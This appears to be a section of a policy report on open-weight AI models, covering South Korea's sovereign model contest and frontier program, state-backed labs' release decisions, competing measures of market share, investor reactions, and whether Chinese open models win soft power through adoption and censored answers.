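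The government also cared where the models came from. In the first round it disqualified the internet company Naver, whose model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry wanted proof that a Korean team could train every part itself, even though Naver had the Qwen weights on its own machines and Alibaba couldn't have switched them off.

All four teams in the second round published their newest models in July 2026. The ministry had originally aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's best recent models. On the Artificial Analysis index, where Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the leading score as 63, they fell well short:

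| Team | Index score | Share of the leading score |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 75% |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% |

The Korean scores come from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The percentages are only a rough guide, since a model with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as capable. Even so, Kan and colleagues note that Motif 3 beat the best American open-weight models of the time, although Motif had fewer than 30 employees.

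Motif then lost the contest. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and Motif did worse with the expert reviewers and test users who decided the rest. Kan and colleagues heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors would take Motif's technology abroad, and they find this puzzling because the contest requires publication. The fear may make more sense for the company's staff than for its weights, since foreigners can download Motif 3 anyway, while the people who know how to build Motif 4 could still leave.

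SK Telecom's entry shows that a model can serve both the public and the military. The company announced the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 in December 2025 and presented it as "AI as public good" (SK Telecom, 2025). It published the weights and also supplied the model for defense applications, which Money Today lists among its strengths in the evaluation. Because the weights are public, the armed forces can keep only their own additions to the model secret.

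Published weights also help the government's plan for a free national AI service. According to 이's column, providers must use qualifying Korean models for at least half of the service. A provider with its own model must still use other Korean companies' models for at least 30%. If those models' weights are public, it can do so without buying hosted access from a competitor. The rule also gives Korean developers a protected market, which may make up for some of the income they lose by publishing their weights.

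### South Korea's second program

By autumn 2026, the ministry had decided that the tournament was too small. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials changed their view after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. They kept the tournament but planned a separate frontier program for 2027, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public money.

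Most of that money, 3.9 trillion won, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest is for training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government wants a model close to the best open ones from China. Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies.

This time the state would buy shares instead of giving grants. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the ministry made this change and opened a new call for applicants to avoid accusations of favoring particular companies (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Private investors would have to match the public money, and an opposition lawmaker put their contribution at 11 trillion won.

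The new arrangement could weaken the case for openness. A ministry can give a grant and ask only for published weights in exchange, but shareholders usually want a financial return, and private shareholders may supply more than half the money here. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, reports that the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment's finances, and quotes Ryu describing the model as a national security and strategic asset. Officials who see a model that way may not want to make it available to everyone.

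The ministry could still require developers to publish the model's weights. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) describes the funding, the performance target and a timetable for the government to choose its investments as early as February 2027, but no rule about the weights. If the program produces a model roughly as good as Chinese ones that anyone can download, the model may be hard to sell abroad even if its weights are withheld. Korean agencies and companies could still pay for it because it is Korean.

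### China's public laboratories

Public laboratories in China have sometimes kept their largest models closed. In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that the science ministry and the city government helped establish in 2018, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The academy released software and smaller models from the project but did not release the full model for download. It has since published many models, including the BGE family for searching text, which has an MIT license.

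The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Shanghai government backs, made a similar choice in 2023. That June it announced InternLM, a model with 104 billion parameters developed with the AI company SenseTime. The laboratory said the model beat ChatGPT on several exams, though it trailed GPT-4. A month later the laboratory published a version with only 7 billion parameters. SenseTime sold AI services to businesses, so the partners may have wanted to keep the larger model for customers.

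By 2025, the laboratory was also publishing its large models. Intern-S1, a model for scientific work released in July, has 241 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 license. Most of those parameters came from Alibaba's Qwen3, which the laboratory trained further on scientific data. Intern-S1-Pro followed in early 2026 with about a trillion parameters.

The laboratory had the same kind of public backing throughout, so this can't explain why it became more open. But the market had changed. In 2023, a Chinese model with 104 billion parameters was rare enough to be worth keeping private. Two years later, people could already download the model Intern-S1 was based on, so the laboratory had much less to gain by withholding its own version.

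### State-owned companies that withheld their best models

Saudi Arabia is the clearest counterexample. In early 2025, the government's data and AI authority published a 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, its Arabic language model, under Apache 2.0. That May, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company HUMAIN, which took over work on ALLaM. In August, HUMAIN released a chat app that ran on a 34-billion-parameter version, but it does not appear to have published that model's weights.

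HUMAIN was far behind the frontier. GPT-5 had come out the same month, and several Chinese companies offered stronger open-weight models. But those competitors had not designed their models mainly for Arabic speakers, and the fund had set up HUMAIN as a business. It could hope to earn money from Saudi users and agencies that wanted a domestic service. A good position in the home market may therefore be enough for a developer to keep its model closed, even if it is far behind the frontier.

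The Russian state owns just over half of Sber, the country's largest bank, which followed a less consistent policy. Sber sold access to its GigaChat models and kept the strongest one, GigaChat 2 MAX, closed when it launched in March 2025. In November, Sber published a preview of its next flagship, with 702 billion parameters, under the MIT license. The state's share had not changed between the two decisions.

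### Public money or little to lose?

All of these developers depended on public money, but the commercial explanation is a better predictor than public ownership of which ones publish weights. The Swiss and Emirati universities had hardly any model sales and published everything they announced. The Technology Innovation Institute reserved hosting rights for its most valuable model, and HUMAIN, which the state set up to make money, withheld its best model.

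Public funding may be one reason developers release their data and code, but some developers without it have done the same. The publicly funded Swiss and Emirati teams released Apertus and K2-V2 with most of what a researcher would need to study how they made the models, while trailing companies such as DeepSeek publish weights but keep their training data private. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also name EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI among the few earlier developers of fully open models. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers, and a Microsoft co-founder's fortune paid for the Allen Institute. Like the Swiss and Emirati teams, both are run by researchers, who need others to be able to check and reuse their work.

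The best evidence that public money can change a release decision comes from South Korea. Before the tournament, LG published its EXAONE models for research only, and companies needed a separate agreement to use them commercially. Naver kept its main HyperCLOVA X models closed and published only small ones. To win government support, both proposed terms that would let other companies use their new models commercially.

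LG and Naver resembled the middle company in the earlier invented example, which published once the government's reward exceeded what it would lose. They had some business to protect, but were far enough behind the frontier that a moderate subsidy could make up for what they would lose by publishing.

The subsidy may not fully explain the companies' openness. They made these proposals in the summer of 2025, when DeepSeek had already pushed many developers toward open weights. Naver had begun publishing small models before the contest started, and Motif had released a model openly before it joined. Motif now has no contest money and no obligation to the ministry, so the terms of its next model will help show how much the subsidy mattered.

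No publicly funded developer has yet had a model at the frontier, where publishing would cost the government that paid for it the most.

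## Does publishing weights win market share?

In the last full week of November 2026, open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of customer spending there, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Which group leads on OpenRouter therefore depends on whether market share is measured by tokens or by spending.

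At least four measures of success are in common use, and each one flatters a different kind of developer:

| Measure | What it counts | Who looks strong | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Copies of the weights that people or programs fetch | Publishers of small, long-established models | All closed models, and any use after the download |
| Tokens | Text that a model reads and writes | Makers of cheap models that agents run for hours | How much the work was worth |
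| Paying customers | Businesses that pay a given company | Closed developers that sell directly | The size of each bill, and anyone running free weights |
| Revenue | Money the developer receives | Makers of expensive models | Money that hosts earn from someone else's model |

The measures differ so much partly because one download can lead to any amount of use. A cloud company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. An automated software test may download a tiny model every time it runs, which adds hundreds of downloads and almost no use.

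### Downloads

Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, tracked weekly downloads of 851,000 models up to August 2025. In the last year of that period, Chinese models received 17% of downloads and American models 15.8%. Much of the rest went to models from hobbyists and online communities.

Hugging Face (2026) later put the Chinese share of downloads at 41% for the year to February 2026, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share for the same year at 36.5%. Together the two countries account for more than three quarters of all downloads in the newer figures but only a third in the older ones, so the two counts must have classified models differently. The Chinese share probably didn't jump from 17% to 41% in six months.

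Lambert and Brand (2026) followed only about 1,500 of the main open models, from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. All three counts put China ahead, so that conclusion seems well supported.

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that small models, those with under 1 billion parameters, have received 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. Download counts are therefore weak evidence of whether publishing a flagship model wins market share.

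Counting adapted versions has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face data showing that people had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by August 2026, but they note that this count doesn't measure market share. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories get 99.2% of downloads, so most of those models probably have hardly any users.

### Tokens, and who sends them

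Token counts can compare the use of open and closed models. The best-known count is a study of 100 trillion tokens that OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in late 2025. Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of use in late 2024 to peaks of nearly 30% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. On average, Chinese open models had about 13% of weekly tokens, open models from the rest of the world had 13.7%, and closed models had about 70%.

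"Global usage" in that headline means use on OpenRouter. a16z's *State of AI* counts more than 5 million developers on the platform, whose software calls AI models. OpenRouter suits developers who like to switch between models, so its users are probably quicker than most to try a cheap new one. The data exclude people using the ChatGPT app and banks with their own Anthropic contracts. OpenRouter was handling about 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion. Even at their peak, Chinese open models on OpenRouter processed only about 3% or 4% as many tokens as OpenAI's API.

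In July 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that open models accounted for about a third of "real-world AI usage" but only 4% of the revenue. The usage figure seems to come from OpenRouter too. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, lists the 100-trillion-token dataset as one of the report's two main sources, and Business Standard (2026) describes the one-third figure as a share of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025.

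The 4% probably belongs with an older and lower share of use. If open models process a share $s$ of all tokens and closed models cost $r$ times as much per token, then open models' share of the money is

$$\frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}.$$

Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 in which open models had about 20% of tokens and closed models cost about six times as much. At those figures, open models would collect 4% of revenue. With a third of the tokens and the same price gap, they would collect nearly 8%. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* pairs the 4% with a 20% share of tokens.

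### The figures for 2026

Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was 31% in the first week of December 2025, and it more than doubled within a year. Vercel, which hosts websites and software, runs a similar service for applications already in use. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July.

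The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that open models' share, apparently of use, had risen from 11% to 19% in a year. 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports that open models accounted for 4% of American businesses' spending on models. The two figures are consistent with the average prices in the survey report, which were $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending.

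| Data | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | About 19% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter |

These sources cover different customers, so the table doesn't show a single trend. Vercel values tokens at list prices and counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), which leaves out Alibaba and Meta. Shares can also change quickly. On one day in August, open-weight models had 62% of Vercel's tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

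Chinese models account for most of the growth in open-model use on OpenRouter. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven Chinese companies processed 83% of open-weight tokens over the year to November 2026, and DeepSeek alone processed 46%. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed about 80 trillion of these, based on figures in 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). China's lead on OpenRouter therefore depends heavily on one very cheap model.

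Token counts also overstate how much useful work a cheap model does. An agent usually resends its earlier instructions and files at every step. In October, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Providers store much of the repeated text and charge about an eighth of the normal input price for it. In November, agents sent 79% of the tokens but made 21% of the requests. A few developers who move their agents to DeepSeek can therefore shift token shares far more than thousands of people who ask a closed model one question each.

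Closed models can lose market share even as their use grows. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their weekly use still grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion.

### Paying customers

Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to American companies, can see which AI developers its customers pay. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). Since 56.8% paid for AI of any kind, about 79% of the AI buyers paid Anthropic. The nearest figure for open models is 6.1%, the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that paid for platforms serving open models in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026).

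Ramp's data understate how many businesses use open models. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers pays no AI developer. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open one, so its customers may be using Chinese weights while paying an American company.

Many developers who try an open model don't build a product on it. In Mozilla's survey, 79% used open models and 51% had deployed one in production, while 63% had deployed a closed one. SlashData, which ran the survey, blames this more on a lack of mature tools and support than on the quality of the models.

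Customer counts also don't show how much each customer spends. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Closed developers could therefore keep nearly all their customers and still lose a lot of income if a few heavy users left. One heavy user, an AI startup called Lindy with 25 employees, was spending more each month on model access than on payroll. In June 2026, it switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4 and said its costs fell by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers and cut its AI spending nearly in half while its token use kept growing.

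When Lindy switched to DeepSeek's model, Anthropic lost Lindy's entire bill. Whoever hosts the model for Lindy gained about a twentieth of that amount, and Lindy saved the rest. Open models can therefore take a large share of use from closed ones while bringing in far less revenue than the closed developers lose.

### Does use become income?

Chinese models accounted for 89% of what the businesses in Menlo's survey spent on open models. Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Qwen 3%, while Meta's Llama had 7%. But open models accounted for only 4% of all spending on models, so Kimi's share of the total was about 2.4%. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had a similar 2.3% of spending in Vercel's July data, so Menlo's stake in Anthropic probably didn't distort this figure much.

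By June 2026, Moonshot had annual recurring revenue (roughly, its current monthly sales multiplied by twelve) of $300 million, according to a press report that Taboga cites. That was three times its level in early March. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That is more than 60 times Moonshot's June 2026 figure. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $122.7 billion on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in 2026.

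Moonshot shows that a company can publish weights and still increase its sales quickly. DeepSeek's models have been used much more, but the company has found it harder to make money from that use. In July, DeepSeek's models handled a quarter of Vercel's tokens, up from less than 1% in April, yet their share of spending barely changed. Moonshot and Zhipu, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, accounted for over 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending.

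Even those payments don't all go to the developer. Other hosts keep everything they earn from DeepSeek's models, and only large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3.

### What investors expected

Revenue so far doesn't show how open models might affect future profits. Investors have to guess, and two papers try to infer their guesses from market prices.

Taboga compares share prices at the start and end of a window of a few days around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. The R1 window begins four days after the release because investors took several days to react.

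| Company or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor companies (SOX index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |

The Nasdaq fell by about the same amount after K3 as after R1, but Nvidia's shares fell much further after R1. Taboga's explanation is that R1 seemed to show developers could build strong models with far less computing power, so investors expected Nvidia to sell fewer chips. K3 was not especially cheap to use, nor was it said to be cheap to train. It mainly showed that customers had one more strong supplier, which fits the steep falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices.

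Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, so if investors did expect R1 to reduce demand for chips, they were wrong. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them.

A share price reflects what investors think a company's future profits are worth, so it moves only when news surprises them. Suppose a company would be worth 100 if no rival released a strong model and 80 if one did. If investors already thought a release 80% likely, they would value the company at 84. When the release came, the shares would fall by less than 5%, even though the release made the company worth a fifth less than it would have been without one. A small fall in a company's share price is therefore poor evidence that a rival's release did it little harm.

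A large fall is hard to interpret too. There was other news in those weeks, and Taboga's figures include the movement of the whole market. The windows are also based on press accounts of when prices moved, which tends to select days with large changes.

It is also hard to judge the effect of openness from the K3 figures, because Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights during the days Taboga examines. Investors were reacting to a strong model and a promise to publish it, and a closed K3 might have hurt Zhipu's shares just as much. Share prices couldn't show whether publishing made the publisher more valuable either, since neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was publicly listed.

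*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* uses more releases, 23 open and 24 closed, from late 2022 to 2025. It asks how the interest rates, or yields, on American government bonds moved in the 15 trading days before and after each one. In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \sum_{s=-15}^{15}\left(\alpha_s O_{t-s} + \beta_s C_{t-s}\right) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in the yield on day $t$, $\mu$ is the average daily change over the whole period, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the change that the other terms don't account for. $O_{t-s}$ and $C_{t-s}$ are the numbers of open and closed releases $s$ days earlier (or $|s|$ days later, if $s$ is negative), and $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ are the extra changes in the yield associated with each open and closed release. Adding up the $\alpha_s$ gives the total change around an open release.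 The equation is based on the assumption that when two releases come close together, their effects add.

Yields on 30-year bonds rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open releases and fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points around closed ones. The difference held up when the analysis left out individual releases or compared the results with randomly chosen dates. The model's test score, its distance from the frontier and whether an open model was Chinese didn't explain the difference. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones.

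Changes in yields around the release of open models are hard to interpret as evidence about market share. Open models might lead many companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would push up interest rates. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger. Developers choose their release dates, so something else may have moved yields at those times.

Share prices would be more relevant, but the paper's results for them are weak. In 2023 and 2024, shares in large American technology companies did somewhat worse around open releases than around closed ones. When 2025 is included, the difference roughly disappears for the S&P 500, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. So neither paper gives good evidence that investors expected published weights to reduce the profits of leading American companies by much.

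### Openness, price or quality?

Open models lead in downloads because closed models can't be downloaded. Low price explains token use better than openness does. In the first week of December 2025, the most-used model on OpenRouter was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap closed model. On Vercel in July, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest closed model in its family, accounted for 85% of the growth in OpenAI's token use. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost even less, about a sixteenth of Vercel's average price per token, and handled more tokens than any other model there.

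Published weights mainly give customers the technical freedom to train a model further, but few use it. Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers customize models this way, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those rely on outside partners to do it. Most of the others presumably choose a model based on price and performance, as they would with a closed one.

Open models were already cheap in 2025, so price alone can't explain the timing. They also had to become good enough to run agents well. OpenRouter says only a few developers had such models in early 2026, and that open models caught up during the year. Once they did, their low prices mattered much more, because agents use so many tokens.

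Publishing weights still helps indirectly. Competing hosts keep prices down, and a customer who won't send data to China can run a Chinese model through an American host. That option is probably worth more to DeepSeek than it would be to OpenAI. Qwen4-Max offers a partial test, because Alibaba withheld its weights and charged less than it had for the open Qwen3.8-Max. If foreign customers adopt the new model just as readily, they probably cared more about price and quality than about the weights.

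Model quality best explains revenue. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel for 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined. Taboga argues that closed developers can charge more partly because they sell finished products that are hard to replace. That matters less on Vercel, where customers supply their own software and can switch models by changing one line of code. These customers still paid for Claude when cheap open models were available, most of all for coding, where Anthropic received over 80% of spending. Moonshot and Zhipu began to earn a noticeable share when they released models that could do some of the same work, and they charged far more for those models than DeepSeek did for its own.

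## Does publishing weights win soft power?

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" around 1990. He meant a country's ability to get what it wants because others find it attractive, without threatening or paying them. In Nye's account it comes from a country's culture, political values and foreign policy. A good free model might add to a country's soft power if people connect the model with that country.

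Dependence gives a supplier's government a different kind of power. A country that relies on a foreign supplier may do what the supplier's government wants, even if it dislikes that government, because it needs the supply. Nye and Robert Keohane analyzed this in the 1970s and concluded that the side that would lose less by ending the relationship has the advantage. Publishing weights could make a country more attractive but give it less power of this kind, since nobody can take the weights back.

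A published model might serve its country in four ways, and heavy use of the model wouldn't prove that any of them had worked:

| Route | How it would help the country | What would show influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | People abroad see the country as a technological leader | People who learn about the model come to think better of the country, or their government copies its policies |
| Developers' goodwill | Programmers feel they owe something to the country that supplied the model | They pick its products over equally good ones, or defend its interests |
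| Values in the answers | Users absorb the political views and omissions trained into the model | Users' opinions move further than those of similar people who used another model |
| Reliance | Users come to need the country's cloud services, chips or technical standards | A foreign government changes a decision for fear of losing them |

### Hopes and motives

In a paper for the research organization RAND, Daniels and Dohmen argue that the United States and China increasingly compete to influence the AI the rest of the world uses, and that open models are becoming an important source of soft power for both. They recommend more American support for open models and recalibrated export controls to counter the influence China hopes to gain. Daniels had written in *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (Daniels, Repnikova and colleagues, 2025) that China seemed intent on building its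 technology into developing countries' AI systems.

There is good evidence that Beijing hopes publishing weights will win it soft power. China's 2017 AI plan listed a stronger international position first among the opportunities AI offered, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by a Swedish defence agency. But the plan is evidence only of what the government wants, and doesn't show whether publishing weights achieves it.

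Companies rarely say they publish weights to increase their country's influence. Liang wanted respect for DeepSeek, and Yang wanted customers for Moonshot. Liu Qingfeng, who chairs the voice-recognition company iFLYTEK, said in October 2025 that China's influence would grow quickly if it helped more countries build large models. iFLYTEK pursued this aim by working with Serbian partners on models for Slavic languages, but Colville and colleagues list it among the few big Chinese developers that keep their models closed.

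### Adoption by country

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and was later Baidu's chief scientist, says that DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models have spread across Africa "far more than American models" (quoted in Gardels, *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*).

The best data by country only partly support Ng. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. An Associated Press story in ClickOrlando (2026) gives DeepSeek's highest market shares as 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, so its share must have been below half in every African country that Microsoft measured. Ng may have meant developers who build on downloaded weights, whom Microsoft's figures for AI products don't capture. Colville and colleagues mention startups in Kenya, Uganda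 and Nigeria that have built chatbots on Chinese open models.

It is also unclear how much of this adoption DeepSeek owes to publishing its weights. Its chatbot is free, and in many places where it became popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Chinese companies also promoted it through partnerships with African telecom services. A closed model could have spread in the same ways.

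DeepSeek was especially popular in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where people have trouble getting American services. A Cuban who uses DeepSeek because ChatGPT is unavailable may feel no attraction to China. Even people who have a choice may use DeepSeek for reasons that have little to do with China. The head of a Nigerian startup that builds on DeepSeek told Bloomberg that such models were flexible and cheap and helped keep data under local control.

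### Prestige and trust

There seems to be no survey of whether people or governments that adopted Chinese models changed their view of China. The closest may be an early 2025 survey of 292 European AI users, cited by Colville and colleagues, in which 87% were willing to use Chinese models. But people can be willing to use a product without liking the country it comes from.

Polls of the general public suggest that China has gained prestige. The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that a clear majority in 11 of them put China ahead of the United States in AI. "Majority" may be too strong, since Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the figure as at least 40% in Canada, Britain and France.

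These answers also seem to depend a lot on how the question is asked. In the Public First poll, 51% of Americans thought the United States was ahead and 24% chose China. But Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026), which reports a survey from late June 2026, found that 36% chose China and 12% the United States. Pew also let people say that the countries were level or that they weren't sure, and about half chose one of those answers.

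Trust in a country's models doesn't follow their prestige. Public First calculated net trust as the share of people who trusted a country's models minus the share who distrusted them. Japan scored highest at +22, while the United States scored +16 and China −8. American companies keep their best models closed, and Japan has no model near the frontier, so people were probably judging the countries more than their release policies. Most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

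Overall opinion of China has improved relative to opinion of the United States. In a Pew survey from February to May 2026, people in 25 of 36 countries and territories viewed China more favorably than the United States, and people in only six preferred the United States, according to Michigan Public (2026). In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, Huang attributes the shift mainly to a collapse in America's reputation. Huang also credits Chinese films and games, electric cars and Xi's diplomacy, including proposals for governing AI, but doesn't mention open models.

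The share of Canadians who call China a reliable partner rose from 14% in 2022 to 44% in 2026, but Microsoft found that DeepSeek use stayed low in North America. Few Canadians can therefore have changed their minds because they used DeepSeek, although news about it may have impressed some of them.

### Censorship and values in the answers

A 2023 Chinese regulation requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described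 Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't explain most of the gap on the more sensitive ones. Pan and Xu think companies were probably complying with the government's rules, but caution that their comparison doesn't prove this.

A Chinese model that rarely refuses sensitive prompts can still give the Chinese government's view in its answers. *R1dacted* (2025) found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign ones that had built on Chinese weights, and found some official framing in all of them. The Japanese company Abeja, which has received government grants, built a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville's team asked it in Japanese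 about human rights in Xinjiang, it said in one answer that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The team used only a few prompts per topic, so their results show that foreign products can inherit this framing but not how often users see it.

On broader moral questions, Chinese models tend to answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys on matters such as loyalty, divorce and euthanasia, which thousands of people in both countries had taken. All twenty models' answers were closer to the Americans', and asking in Chinese made only a small difference. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also found DeepSeek's models closer to American values. Of the models it tested, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when prompted in Chinese, came close to Chinese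 answers.

The results are different when the questions are about politicians. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 19 models were asked to describe 3,991 political figures, models from different regions favored different people. The two results are compatible if models pick up their general morality from much the same text, while developers train the politically sensitive answers separately. Ng's main example of soft power is what a model tells people about Tiananmen Square. A Chinese model may well give Beijing's view on that, but it could still give a fairly American answer about divorce.

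Beijing may not need Chinese models to spread its views. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

### Do the answers change minds?

An experiment with 403 Americans suggests that distrust of a foreign model does little to stop it from changing people's minds. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had each participant debate a chatbot described as either American or Chinese. Every chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. Before the debate, participants trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" chatbot less, but it persuaded them about as much as the "American" one did.

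The debates were about government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, so they don't show whether a Chinese model can improve someone's opinion of China. Most users also don't ask a model to argue with them. It would be much more informative to randomly assign people to use a Chinese or an American model for several months and measure their views of both countries before and after.

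ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that DeepSeek and other Chinese models have become competitive worldwide, although critics once expected censorship to hold them back. Usage figures support this. But users' tolerance of censorship isn't evidence of influence, since a programmer who uses DeepSeek to fix code may never see a political answer.

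### What downloaded weights do to leverage

Users who dislike a model's politics can alter the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how outside groups trained R1 on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, or removed the parameters most closely tied to censorship. The altered models refused less often and kept most of their abilities. Colville and colleagues report that versions with the refusals removed could still give the official framing, which is harder to detect and remove than a refusal. Most companies never customize a model's weights.

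*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products can pass on DeepSeek's restrictions without their users knowing. That helps Beijing spread its views but does nothing for China's prestige, because people can't admire China for a model they don't know is Chinese. Permissive licenses make such hidden use likely, since they don't require a product to tell its users which model it runs on. Moonshot requires large products to display the name "Kimi K3", which gives some of the credit to the company, and perhaps to China.

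Once users have downloaded a model, its developer can only threaten to withhold the next version, and many users don't seem to be in a hurry to upgrade. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had over 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, when it was more than a year old. A newer and larger Qwen3 model had 1.29 million. Automated downloads inflate such numbers, but developers also built more than 2,800 models on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in those two months.

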